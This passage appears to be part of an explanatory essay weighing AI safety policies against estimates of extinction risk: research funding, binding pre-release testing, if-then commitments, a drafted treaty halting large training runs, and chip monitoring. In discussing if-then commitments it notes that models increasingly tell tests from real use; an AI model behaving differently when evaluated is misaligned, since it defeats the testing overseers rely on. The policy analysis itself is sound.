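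Justifying **research and monitoring** requires the least confidence about the risk. On the assumptions above, a program that removed one hundredth of a 1-in-10,000 risk would be worth up to $8.2 billion. Research is also easy to stop, and it can show that the danger is smaller than people feared, so people can support it because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. The main doubt is whether more money would produce useful results or just more papers.

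**Binding safety requirements** need more justification, because they cost companies money and delay products that people want. Examples include independent testing before release, secure isolation during tests, and limits on what an AI agent may do without human approval. A risk of around 1 in 100 would easily justify effective requirements that cost tens of billions of dollars. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower might still support the same requirements because they reduce cyberattacks and accidents.

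Governments can also make a requirement conditional. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer promises to add specific safeguards once its models reach a set level of ability. Several companies have made such promises voluntarily, and a law could make them binding. This approach suits uncertain knowledge well because the expensive safeguards are required only if the dangerous ability appears. But it depends on tests that can detect the ability, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues also report that nobody has settled how dangerous an ability must be before safeguards become mandatory.

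**A halt to development** would take by far the most confidence to justify. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for one. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations and monitor runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research and could last for decades, but people could keep using existing AI.

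Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison supports strict safety requirements more directly than a halt, because many countries regulate nuclear plants heavily and still let them run. Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is not usually the best response to a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think that nobody knows how to align it and that the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it.

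To estimate roughly what a halt would require, suppose it lasts 20 years, halves the extinction risk, and leads to 3 million deaths a year from lost medical benefits, or 60 million in all.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Lives lost through delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 410 million | 60 million |
| 1 in 100 | 41 million | 60 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 410,000 | 60 million |

With these invented numbers, a halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 1.5%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 3%, which is high enough to justify a halt, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is too low. Whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 therefore changes the answer. Counting future generations would make the threshold much lower, and greater benefits from AI would raise it.

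The result also depends on how well the halt works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the risk would have to be above 7%. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, other countries would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the political will for a global agreement doesn't exist yet, and that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. A supporter of a halt therefore has to be fairly confident that the danger is large, that countries would obey, and that researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer.

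Precautions that could wait when a danger seemed decades away may be urgent when it could be a few years away, even if its probability is the same. In 2020 Ord wrote that existential risk from AI was a reason for due caution, not for abandoning the technology. He came to favor a moratorium on superintelligence after advanced AI had begun to look much closer, although his estimate of the risk was still 1 in 10 in 2024.

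Governments could also prepare for a halt without starting one, for instance by recording where the most powerful chips are and developing ways to check how their owners use them. This costs much less than a halt, so a lower probability of catastrophe would justify it. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as chips spread and training methods improve. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should be ready to change course, but they expect monitoring data centers to become impractical as training gets cheaper. They think enforcing limits would require increasingly draconian measures.
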